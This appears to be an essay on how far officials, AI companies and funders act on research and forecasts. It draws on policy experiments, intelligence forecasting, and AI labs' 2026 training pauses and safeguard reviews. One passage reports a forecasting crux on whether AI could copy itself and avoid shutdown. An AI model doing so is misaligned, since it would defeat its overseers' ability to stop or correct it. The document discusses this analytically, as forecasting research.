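A regulator who receives a study in time may still ignore it. In the formula for the value of a quick answer, u is the chance that a decision-maker switches when a result favours switching. The values used for u so far were invented. Economists have run experiments on officials that help estimate it, though these concern much smaller decisions than how to govern AI.

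### A 45-minute session for mayors

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, studied 1,818 Brazilian mayors who attended a convention in late 2016, and invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to an optional session on raising local tax revenue. A local instructor answered questions, handed out a short summary and presented trials showing that more people pay their taxes when the government sends them a reminder letter. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent reminders.

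Of the invited mayors, 37.9% attended. Attending raised the chance that a municipality used reminders by 10.3 percentage points, compared with a rate of 31.7% in the group without invitations. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be between about zero and 21 points.

To get from this result to u, it helps to leave out the municipalities that would have sent reminders anyway. If the mayors who attended were otherwise like the rest, 68.3% of them would not have used reminders without the session. The share of these whose choice the session changed is:

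10.3 / 68.3 ≈ 15%

Most invited mayors never heard the findings. Across all invited mayors, the effect falls to about 3.9 points and the share who changed their choice to about 6%.

The conditions were favourable because reminder letters are cheap and uncontroversial, mayors wanted the revenue and had the power to act, and the invitation came from an association they trusted. Hjort and colleagues found no clear evidence that any type of mayor or municipality responded more than others. They can't rule out that a recommendation with no research behind it would have worked as well.

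In their other experiment, the researchers asked 764 local officials to estimate how much a programme for young children would raise test scores, then offered them the result of a real study in exchange for lottery tickets. The officials were willing to give up tickets worth about $36 on average. After seeing a result, they moved their estimates about a third of the way towards it, although roughly a quarter did not change theirs at all.

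### Cities that ran the tests themselves

Officials might be expected to trust a test more if they helped to run it. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that uses psychology to improve public services. Each trial compared versions of a letter, email or similar message, for example one asking drivers to pay overdue fines. City staff had helped to design the messages and had cleared any legal or political obstacles beforehand. Two to six years later, the researchers asked each department whether it was using the tested version:

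| Trials | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| All 73 | 27% |
| The new version did worse | 25% |
| It did better, but not significantly | 25% |
| It did significantly better | 30% |
| Smallest third of effects | 17% |
| Largest third of effects | 38% |
| The city's contact for the trial had left | 19% |
| The contact still worked there | 33% |
| The city had not sent such a message before | 12% |
| The city already sent such a message | 67% |

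The 27% does not measure how often cities followed the evidence. Cities that followed it would have adopted the versions that did well and dropped the ones that did badly, but adoption was only 5 points higher after a significant improvement than after a worse result. The gap in adoption between the trials with the largest and smallest effects was 21 points, but it was not statistically significant. With so few trials, the evidence could have mattered somewhat more than this, or not at all.

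Adoption depended most on whether the city already sent the message. A department that mails a fine notice every month only has to change the wording, whereas a new message needs someone to organise the mailing again after the trial ends. Cities that didn't adopt a new message usually sent nothing. Researchers and behavioural-science staff who predicted the results expected the adoption rate to be 11 percentage points higher for existing messages than for new ones, but the actual gap was 55 points.

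Forgetting does not explain much of this. Of the 15 city contacts who reported remembering a trial's results, 14 recalled them correctly, according to DellaVigna and colleagues. Asked what would help them adopt successful messages, city employees rated priority from their leaders as a key factor and stronger evidence as one of the least helpful. Adopting every effective version would have raised the cities' target outcomes by an average of 2.70 percentage points, and the cities achieved about a third of that.

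Adoption rates vary widely in the comparable studies that DellaVigna and colleagues list. At a car rental firm, none of ten sites kept a pricing change that had been tested there, while 24% of development projects with American aid grants reached over a million people, and China extended 54% of its regional policy experiments to the whole country. Like the 27%, these figures include adoption that might have happened without the test.

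*Scaling Charitable Incentives* (2025) argues that policymakers weigh several goals, so they may reasonably reject the option with the best causal evidence if it does badly on another goal. For instance, a mayor can accept the research on reminder letters and still not send them because she expects them to anger voters.

### How officials read a result

Even officials who want to follow the evidence may misread it. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, ran experiments at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops with government officials, aid agency staff and researchers. Participants spread their probability over a range of possible effects for a programme, saw new results, and then did so again. Vivalt and Coville compared their answers with Bayes' rule, the standard way to combine an old estimate with new evidence:

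New estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

k = (old uncertainty)² / [(old uncertainty)² + (study's uncertainty)²]

Suppose an official expects school meals to raise attendance by 4 percentage points, with an uncertainty of 2 points (one standard deviation), and a study then finds no effect. If the study's uncertainty is 1 point, k is 0.8 and the official should expect a rise of 0.8 points. If its uncertainty is 4 points, k is 0.2 and the official should still expect a rise of 3.2 points.

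Participants did not distinguish enough between precise and imprecise results, and they changed their beliefs more in response to good news than bad. In this setting, the two biases together could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10% larger than Bayes' rule would give, with a margin of error 31% too narrow. Officials began more optimistic and more confident than researchers, despite knowing less about the programmes, but Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in bias between the groups. Unlike these participants, the Brazilian officials showed no clear preference for good news.

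Quick studies are usually less precise than slow ones, so officials who ignore precision are more likely to act on them, including when they shouldn't. The formula for a study's value assumes that a decision-maker who switches has good reason to. An official who switches because of a very rough estimate increases uptake but may make a worse decision.

Presentation can reduce the problem. Participants responded more sensibly to precision when they saw the number of people in a study than when they saw the equivalent confidence interval. In an experiment reported in *All a-board* (2023), more than 2,000 American education officials changed their beliefs more when the evidence came with a clear description of how the researchers had obtained it. They also preferred large studies, studies at several sites and studies of places like their own. An analyst with three weeks, which is too short for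 a large study, can still explain in two plain sentences what they compared and how many cases they had.

### A market inside the intelligence agencies

Governments have been less receptive to forecasts than to trial results. In 2003 Congress stopped a Pentagon agency from opening a website where anyone could bet on coups and terrorist attacks (Los Angeles Times, 2012). But by 2012 the intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, was running a four-year, $50 million programme on combining many people's forecasts.

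*Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) describes two projects that began in 2010. One was a prediction market on the agencies' classified network, where staff traded with points instead of money. A contract might be worth one point if North Korea tested a nuclear weapon by a certain date, so a price of 0.6 meant a probability of about 60%. The market collected an estimated 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. The other project was a forecasting competition. The winner, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, asked people for probabilities directly and gave more weight to those with the best records. Its forecasts were more accurate than the market's.

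One interviewee estimated that 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports cited the market during its ten years. None of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to use the competition's forecasts in a finished report, although the agencies circulated its training materials.

The market ended because no agency would take it over. The National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments for senior officials, accepted responsibility for it but later handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a permanent service was outside their job of developing new methods, and the funding expired in 2020.

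Samotin and colleagues asked 25 national security professionals how to make such projects permanent, and sorted their answers by the obstacle they implied. Sixty percent pointed to bureaucratic politics, such as analysts who had built careers on their expertise and had little reason to promote a rival source. Fifty-six percent said decision-makers weren't interested in probabilities, and 48% said people didn't know how accurate the forecasts were. Only 8% said the platforms were hard to use or understand. All the interviewees already knew the projects, and many had links to forecasting research, so other officials might have given different reasons.

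Some doubts about the prediction market were also reasonable. Research found it more accurate than intelligence reports, but *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* disputes that finding, noting that ordinary reports also combine several people's opinions because colleagues and managers review them. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that American intelligence standards require analysts to give their confidence in the evidence as well as a probability, but a market price doesn't show whether traders had inside information or were following social media.

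Britain's government also built a forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, run by the office that oversees standards in British intelligence assessment. It had about 2,000 forecasters by February 2023, when INFER (2023), an American forecasting programme, announced that the two would compare forecasts on identical questions about science and technology. The Swift Centre's executive director has since written that the UK closed its internal forecasting market, but doesn't say when or why. In August 2024 the Cabinet Office (2024) was looking for a company to supply a ready-made crowd-forecasting platform for "high priority questions", so at least part of the government still wanted crowd forecasts.

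### A former Treasury adviser's complaint

The director set out his wider criticism in *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers*. He was previously a senior policy adviser at the British Treasury, where he led the team handling its economic and financial response to the war in Ukraine. He thinks forecasters spend weeks on the exact wording of questions that no official has asked. Senior officials often don't know which risks to look at, and people who build AI forecasting tools for government have told him that users want help finding the right question more than they want a probability.

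He also says that when an official puts a percentage in a briefing for a minister, the minister's private office or a senior official sends it back as too technical. If the percentage does reach the minister, the minister may not know what to do with it. He says he worked with ministers who couldn't read a graph properly.

He thinks the main benefit of a forecast comes earlier, when two people in the same meeting discover that their probabilities are 40 points apart. Both might have called the event "likely" and assumed they agreed. Suppose one official thinks there is a 30% chance that AI companies will obey a voluntary reporting rule, and another thinks 70%. When they compare numbers, the first explains that two companies have already told her they won't. That can change the advice even if the final memo includes no probabilities.

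This is persuasive about how briefings work, but it is one person's experience, and he runs an organisation that provides the workshops he recommends. He also undervalues accuracy. Learning that two colleagues disagree doesn't show which is right, and the group may settle on the more senior person's number. He is right that a few points of accuracy rarely matter to a minister, but they can when a decision is close and the stakes are large.

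Defenders of forecasting accept much of the complaint. At a June panel reported by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, said that researchers often start from the academic literature when they should start from questions policymakers care about. Tetlock argued for numbers because a phrase such as "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80%, which lets experts avoid ever being wrong. Juliette Kayyem, a former homeland security official, wants predictions to inform officials up to the point of decision, with a person responsible for what happens next. In her field, a forecast that doesn't prevent a disaster can still help officials prepare for it, which may reduce deaths from 100,000 to 4,000.

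The better-tested forecasting methods have a good record on accuracy. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of over 100 books and articles, concludes that it would be irresponsible for governments to ignore them, though it acknowledges that policymakers often do. It finds much less support for scenario exercises, in which officials imagine several possible futures. Researchers who studied such exercises in Dutch provinces and towns struggled to connect them to any later policy. Participants in a 1997 exercise on New Zealand's health system said twenty years later that people had discussed the scenarios briefly and then forgotten them. The US Coast Guard has done better by repeating its exercise every few years. Its planning in 1998 helped it adapt quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

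Where the work is done in government therefore seems to matter at least as much as its accuracy. A report on American government forecasting by Perry World House (2022), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, covers this question, along with how to write the forecasting questions and how to include probabilities in analysts' normal methods. A forecast included in a briefing the minister already reads has the same kind of advantage as the cities' existing letters.

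### Read, cited or decisive?

Officials may read a finding without acting on it. The American cities, for example, received the results of their own trials but adopted only 30% of the messages that had done significantly better. Officials may also cite a finding to support a choice they have already made. The €31 billion estimate of the AI Act's cost stayed in use for years, but nobody has shown that it changed a vote. Citations can also understate influence, since an analyst may check a prediction market and rewrite a paragraph without mentioning the market.

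California's law on frontier AI shows how hard it is to tell these apart. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill by Senator Scott Wiener, in September 2024. The scholars who then advised him published a draft of their report in March 2025 and the final version in June. That September, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns.

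The law's opening section cites the group and endorses its principles, so someone involved clearly read the report. Wiener added the publication and reporting duties in July, a few weeks after the report's final version appeared, which is also consistent with the report having influenced the law. Much of the law matches what the scholars favoured, although they also saw value in outside assessments of AI systems, which the law doesn't require.

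It is less clear that the report changed the choice. The vetoed bill already included published safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, along with yearly audits and stronger penalties. These ideas therefore predated the scholars' work, and Newsom might have signed a milder bill without the report. Most plausibly, the report helped the governor and the senator agree on which parts to keep. The law contains no forecast of when dangerous systems will arrive or how likely a catastrophe is, so it is evidence about whether governments act on expert advice rather than on forecasts.

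In Brazil, Hjort and colleagues could separate influence from coincidence because they chose at random which mayors to invite. Random selection isn't possible with a single law. An official could still provide useful, though weaker, evidence by writing down her intended choice before reading a study. That would at least show whether she later changed her mind.

### What uptake should a researcher assume?

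No experiment has measured u for a decision about AI. The evidence from other decisions suggests rough ranges, which depend on who wanted the answer and how easily they can use it:

| Situation | Plausible chance of a switch |
|---|---|
| Nobody asked for the finding, and no office is responsible for using it | 0–5% |
| An official who can act hears the finding directly, and acting is cheap | 5–20% |
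| The official asked for the study, and the change fits something the office already does | 20–50% |

These ranges are judgements. The first is based on the American prediction market, and the second is based on the share of mayors who changed their choice, which was 6% of those invited and 15% of those who attended. The third is the least certain. Cities adopted 67% of the changes to existing messages, but the share adopted because of evidence should be lower, since cities adopted many changes regardless of the results.

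AI policy could fall above or below these ranges. A switch is less likely for an audit law than for a reminder letter, because the law costs far more and has organised opponents. But heads of government now pay attention to AI, whereas city employees said they lacked priority from their leaders.

Whether a study is worth running can depend on which range applies. In the earlier example of a funder with $100 million, the quick study broke even at an uptake of about 4% without a deadline and about 9% with a deadline after one year. At the 6% uptake found among invited mayors, a government choosing between two similar programmes would gain little from that study without the deadline and would lose money with it. At the 15% found among mayors who attended, the study would be worth its cost in both cases. The slower, more accurate study needed an uptake of about 27% even without a deadline, so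 it would be worth running only for an official who had asked for it.

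## Do AI companies and funders act on forecasts and research findings?

Nobody seems to have tested whether AI companies or foundations act on research with an experiment like the one on Brazilian mayors. Most of the evidence comes from their own announcements and from the people who supply them with research. In 2026, some of those people argued publicly with a critic about whether forecasting had improved any important decision.

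### The dispute over funding forecasting

Marcus, a forecaster, ranked first on the prediction site Manifold for about a year. In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), he estimates that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, have put nearly $100 million into forecasting. He compares forecasting with work that has freed hundreds of millions of hens from cages and a malaria charity that has saved about 200,000 lives, and he knows of no forecast that led to a demonstrably better decision about anything comparable. He thinks supporters are looking for a problem to fit a tool they already have, and that forecasting feels productive because it is an enjoyable game.

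The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that he shares many of these concerns and that forecasting research has had far less impact than he had hoped. But he says the institute has informed AI companies' policies on the safeguards they need as their models improve, advised senior American security officials, and informed grants by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). He can't publish most of the details because the work is confidential.

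Marcus's figure of $100 million is plausible but hard to confirm. Open Philanthropy gave the institute $6.3 million over three years, and its *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* records another $10.08 million, awarded in February 2025. A commenter put all of Open Philanthropy's forecasting grants for 2025 at $15.9 million, which probably includes the second award. Adding the $6.3 million and the $15.9 million gives about $22 million, less than a quarter of Marcus's total. The rest would have to come from other years, other funders and platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold, for which he gives only rough amounts. Marcus also wrote that the Swift Centre had received millions, but he accepted a correction from the Centre, which said that it hadn't and that most of its income came from clients.

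The total also depends on what counts as forecasting. One commenter estimated that forecasting receives about $10 million a year of the funding for AI and other long-term risks, but only if it includes projects such as AI 2027 and METR. Anyone who counts METR's costs should also count its benefits, including the November report that changed Lifland's forecasts.

Marcus's claim about results is harder to test, because he is claiming that something doesn't exist. One good case would refute it, though it wouldn't show that $100 million was well spent. The chief executive offers several, and an outsider can check some of them:

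| The chief executive's claim | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| The institute informed AI companies' safety policies | Nothing specific, because the work is confidential |
| It advised senior American security officials | Nothing specific, for the same reason |
| Major reports for policymakers cite its research | The citations, which don't show that anyone decided differently |
| Its tournament partly inspired a call for better AI benchmarks | The text of the call |

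The confidential claims may well be true. The Swift Centre also says that it has worked with leading AI companies and is advising a British minister's team, and it can't give details either. Clients who pay for forecasts probably expect to use them, though a company might mainly want to show a regulator that it had consulted forecasters. But acting on a forecast doesn't necessarily improve a decision. For example, a forecast that underestimates a danger could lead a company to weaken safeguards it needs.

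The institute's funders can judge better because it has shown them some of its confidential cases. On 25 February 2026, Coefficient Giving announced in a note on its *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting tools that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer of the proposals than planned. The fund stopped on 30 March, but Coefficient Giving still makes what it considers key forecasting grants through other funds. It evidently still values some forecasting work, but the confidential cases did not persuade it to keep a separate fund. Some funding also remains elsewhere. *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, from a group that built forecasting tools, notes that two funders interested in such work closed fairly quickly, but *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* lists forecasting among the fields that the new fund will support.

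A grantmaker at Founders Pledge, another funder, took a position between the two sides. He is a superforecaster and investigated a grant to start a forecasting team at a security think tank. Most of the people he interviewed valued the final probability less than the work that goes into a forecast, such as finding useful questions and bringing disagreements into the open. He thinks paying for more precision is probably a waste, because he knows of no important institution that would respond differently to a 65% forecast than to a 63% one.

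Marcus's objection is much weaker against projects that take little time. In the comments on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, the organiser of a yearly survey of AI forecasts says he spent 18 hours setting up the 2026 edition, and guesses that his helpers spent 20–60 hours. The survey is meant to show how fast AI is moving compared with expectations and who predicts it well, not to guide decisions directly. He isn't sure how much difference it has made and calls the decision to run it borderline. But it took at most about two weeks of one person's work, so a small benefit would be enough to justify it. A platform that costs millions of dollars a year needs much better evidence. Another commenter is planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions, which could provide some of that evidence.

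### How a tournament contributed to $25 million in grants

The chief executive's best public example concerns benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems. Forecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk expected AI to score near the maximum on most existing benchmarks within a few years. Their disagreements about the danger from AI had little to do with those scores. The chief executive says the institute was told that these findings contributed to Open Philanthropy's decision to fund better benchmarks.

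Cotra (2023), in *Two New Requests for Proposals*, announced the call on 10 November 2023. Some experts thought that AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, would outperform professionals at almost everything within five to twenty years. Others expected a modest effect on a few industries. Open Philanthropy argued that existing benchmarks couldn't settle this, because almost none of them measured difficult, open-ended work. It wanted new ones with three properties:

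- **Construct validity.** The test measures what it is supposed to measure, which usually means using tasks from real jobs.
- **Consequential tasks.** Success at the hardest tasks would clearly matter, for example because an agent that could do them might replace many workers or steal billions of dollars.
- **A continuous scale.** Scores rise gradually as agents improve, so that people have some warning.

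The call cites the tournament in a footnote to support the claim that debate rarely produces agreement. According to Open Philanthropy, the most concerned third of participants gave a median 7.5% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, while the least concerned third gave 0.01%. But both groups expected the best AI system in 2030 to score about 87% on the MATH benchmark and 89% on MMLU, so knowing the actual scores would not help anyone decide which group to believe.

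Another footnote cites the institute's 2023 experiment, then unpublished. The experiment's best shared crux was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The concerned group's median forecast was 28.3%, and the sceptics' was 1%.

Bayes' rule shows why a test like this is more useful. Suppose a funder trusts the two groups equally. If evaluators find these abilities, the probability that the concerned group has the better view of AI rises from 50% to:

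0.283 / (0.283 + 0.01) ≈ 97%

If they don't, it falls to 0.717 / (0.717 + 0.99), or 42%. When both groups make the same forecast, as they did for MATH and MMLU, a matching result leaves the funder at 50%.

The call therefore supports part of the chief executive's account. Open Philanthropy clearly read the institute's work, used it to argue that the existing tests couldn't resolve the dispute, and thanked the institute's Ezra Karger for comments on a draft. But in the footnote, it cites the 2030 forecasts to show that the groups agreed, not to warn that the tests would soon become too easy. Open Philanthropy doesn't say that the tournament prompted the call, and it gives other reasons too, such as the surprisingly fast progress of models like GPT-4 and criticism of benchmarks from researchers on all sides. The chief executive claims only that the tournament "partially inspired" the call,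 and Open Philanthropy might well have launched a similar one without the tournament.

The call closed in July 2024 after funding $25 million in grants. One was a $547,452 grant from Open Philanthropy to Carnegie Mellon University for a test based on tasks that software engineers, managers and accountants do on the web. According to Coefficient Giving, a companion call for studies of AI's effects led to another $2 million in grants, including one for a panel of expert forecasters. In 2025 the funder opened a successor call, described in *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, which offered $200,000 to $5 million per grant for more demanding benchmarks and related work.

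The tournament could have repaid its cost by making the $25 million in grants slightly more useful. Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 for the tournament, or 0.3% of that sum, though the total cost was probably higher. If the findings made the grants 1% more useful, they were worth about $250,000. But this case can't justify the whole $100 million, because the gain would be worth at most $25 million, even if the grants would have achieved nothing without the tournament. Benchmarks can also do harm by helping developers build more dangerous agents, a risk that Open Philanthropy considered and accepted.

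The tournament underestimated AI progress, but that hardly matters here because Open Philanthropy used the two groups' agreement, which is real whether or not their shared forecast was right. Funders can sometimes learn more by comparing forecasts than by relying on any one of them.

The process took much longer than a few weeks. The call opened about a year after the tournament ended and less than six months after the later experiment. Applicants could then expect to wait about two weeks for a first response, six weeks for an investigation and another four to six weeks for the money. The work could take up to two years. Someone who expects transformative AI within two years would need a faster way to turn a finding into a useful test.

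Open Philanthropy was more likely to act on the finding because it had helped to pay for both the tournament and the experiment, its staff could see results before publication, and making grants was already their job. The same finding would probably have had less effect on a funder that had to create a new programme to use it.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

The public record of forecasts changing decisions at AI companies is even thinner. There is more evidence about tests and investigations, because OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in the summer of 2026. The order of events rules out some explanations:

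| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | A security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, involves OpenAI's models |
| 25–28 July | The UK AI Security Institute tests recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Early August | The AI Security Institute publishes its results |
| 7 August | OpenAI determines that its coming model, Astra, may have critical cybersecurity abilities |
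| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training and a hold on its largest planned run |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish reports on the Hugging Face incident |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the largest run |
| 31 August | Anthropic announces that it has halted some outside tests and paused some training |
| 20 September | OpenAI begins another pause after a new incident |
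| 28 September | News breaks that OpenAI has shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training |
| 22 October | METR and Redwood Research publish a review of OpenAI's internal safeguards |

The reports of 26 August cannot have caused the pause and the hold that OpenAI had announced eight days earlier. The investigators may have shared some findings with OpenAI privately before then, but there is no public evidence that they did. The first known training decision after the reports came out was to restart OpenAI's largest run, which OpenAI later said it did on 28 August. Two days is very little time to read the reports and change a plan, so the restart doesn't mean that the reports were reassuring.

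Anthropic's pause probably also began before the reports appeared. On 31 August, the company wrote that it had stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The pause came before the reports if those weeks were already over when the company wrote this.

The AI Security Institute's test is a good example of fast research, as it took four days and the institute reported within about eleven. Liu (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the test among the events behind OpenAI's slowdown. But OpenAI's statement of 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, names two other developments, the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra. Also, if the two-week pause had ended by 18 August, it began by about 4 August, when the institute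 was only just publishing its results. OpenAI could have heard about them earlier, but there is no public evidence that it did, or that the test changed its plans.

### What moved each decision?

The best-supported explanation for OpenAI's August decisions is that it acted on its own evidence. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous abilities, requires stronger protection for a model that may be "Critical" in cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools after the finding of 7 August. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. The company also kept many projects paused until it could move them to more secure systems, and said that the new standards had caused significant costs and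 delays.

Public pressure may have contributed, because the Hugging Face incident had been public for weeks. OpenAI, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, said that developing and testing more capable models internally had become riskier and that it needed time to meet its own standards. Liu reports that some readers suspected a marketing exercise, or an excuse that any company could use for a disappointing training run, and pointed out that outsiders couldn't verify the security work. But OpenAI had commercial reasons not to slow down. Its revenue grew 18% from the first quarter to the second, to $6.7 billion, and some investors were disappointed that it was growing much more slowly than Anthropic's. I think the security explanation is more likely, mainly because OpenAI applied a rule it had already written and accepted visible disadvantages, although almost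 all the evidence comes from OpenAI.

In September, OpenAI again had internal evidence of a problem. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company tested its defences during the pause, found weaknesses and repaired them before resuming. OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, according to a September Reuters report that cited the Wall Street Journal. The company was under close public scrutiny by then, which could have made a cautious decision easier, but the tests gave it a specific reason for this one.

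Anthropic's reasons for acting in August are less clear. The company had disclosed its own security incidents in July, and the AI Security Institute had tested its models around the same time. Internal evidence and outside research could both have contributed, and the dates are too close together to tell their effects apart.

| Decision | Best-supported cause | Other possible influences |
|---|---|---|
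| OpenAI's August pause and hold | Its own incident and tests of Astra | Public pressure, the AI Security Institute |
| Anthropic's summer pause | Unclear | Its own incidents, the AI Security Institute, public pressure |
| OpenAI's September pause | A new internal incident | Public pressure |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests | Public pressure |
| OpenAI's repairs after the METR and Redwood review | Outside research | Its own security work |

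OpenAI's repairs after an outside security review are the clearest example of a company using outside research. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had since fixed every one that affected the safeguards for its products. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, so the evidence that OpenAI acted on the findings depends partly on the company's word. The review appeared three weeks after training resumed, and nothing public shows that it affected the decision to resume.

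Security vulnerabilities are an easy kind of finding to act on. Someone at the company is already responsible for security, a repair usually costs much less than a long pause, and hardly anyone will argue against fixing the flaw. For example, according to The Straits Times, the developers of Brotli, a widely used data-compression program, had fixed a mistake in its source code in February but had not released a new version, because nobody knew that the mistake was a security risk. They released updated versions only after OpenAI found the risk while testing its own defences and disclosed it.

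Forecasts about when AI will become dangerous rarely come with such an obvious next step. A company that hears there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 can't tell from that which server to repair or which model to delay.

### When a company changes its pledge

A company is more likely to act on a particular result if it promises in advance to do so, though it can later change a rule it wrote itself. OpenAI's Critical threshold is a promise of this kind, as is the foundation director's written rule for choosing between legal aid and audits.

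Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which protections its models need. It used to include a pledge to pause development if the company didn't have adequate safeguards, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor reported that month that the company had made the change to avoid slowing its development. Competition therefore explains the change better than internal evidence of danger, outside research or public pressure for more safety.

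The change reduces the value of some research. Suppose an outside team might find that Anthropic's safeguards are inadequate, and that Anthropic would have kept its old promise to pause with a probability of 60%. If there is a 25% chance that the company has a significant lead when the finding arrives, and it would pause only then, the probability of a pause falls to:

0.60 × 0.25 = 15%

The study would cost the same and be just as accurate, but it would be only a quarter as likely to lead to a pause. These probabilities are invented, and a finding could still lead to a less drastic response, such as better monitoring or a delayed release.

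A company can also pause without such a pledge. In the summer, six months after dropping its pledge, Anthropic announced that it had paused some of its riskier training. The pause was partial and lasted a few weeks, so it was a much smaller sacrifice than a general halt that might let a competitor overtake the company.

Before starting a study for an AI company, a researcher can check whether the result would trigger a rule in the company's current safety policy. If it would, the researcher can ask who can waive or rewrite that rule, and whether they would have to disclose the change publicly. If it wouldn't, it may be better to inform a smaller decision that a named employee can make without stopping the company's work, such as which safeguard to repair first.
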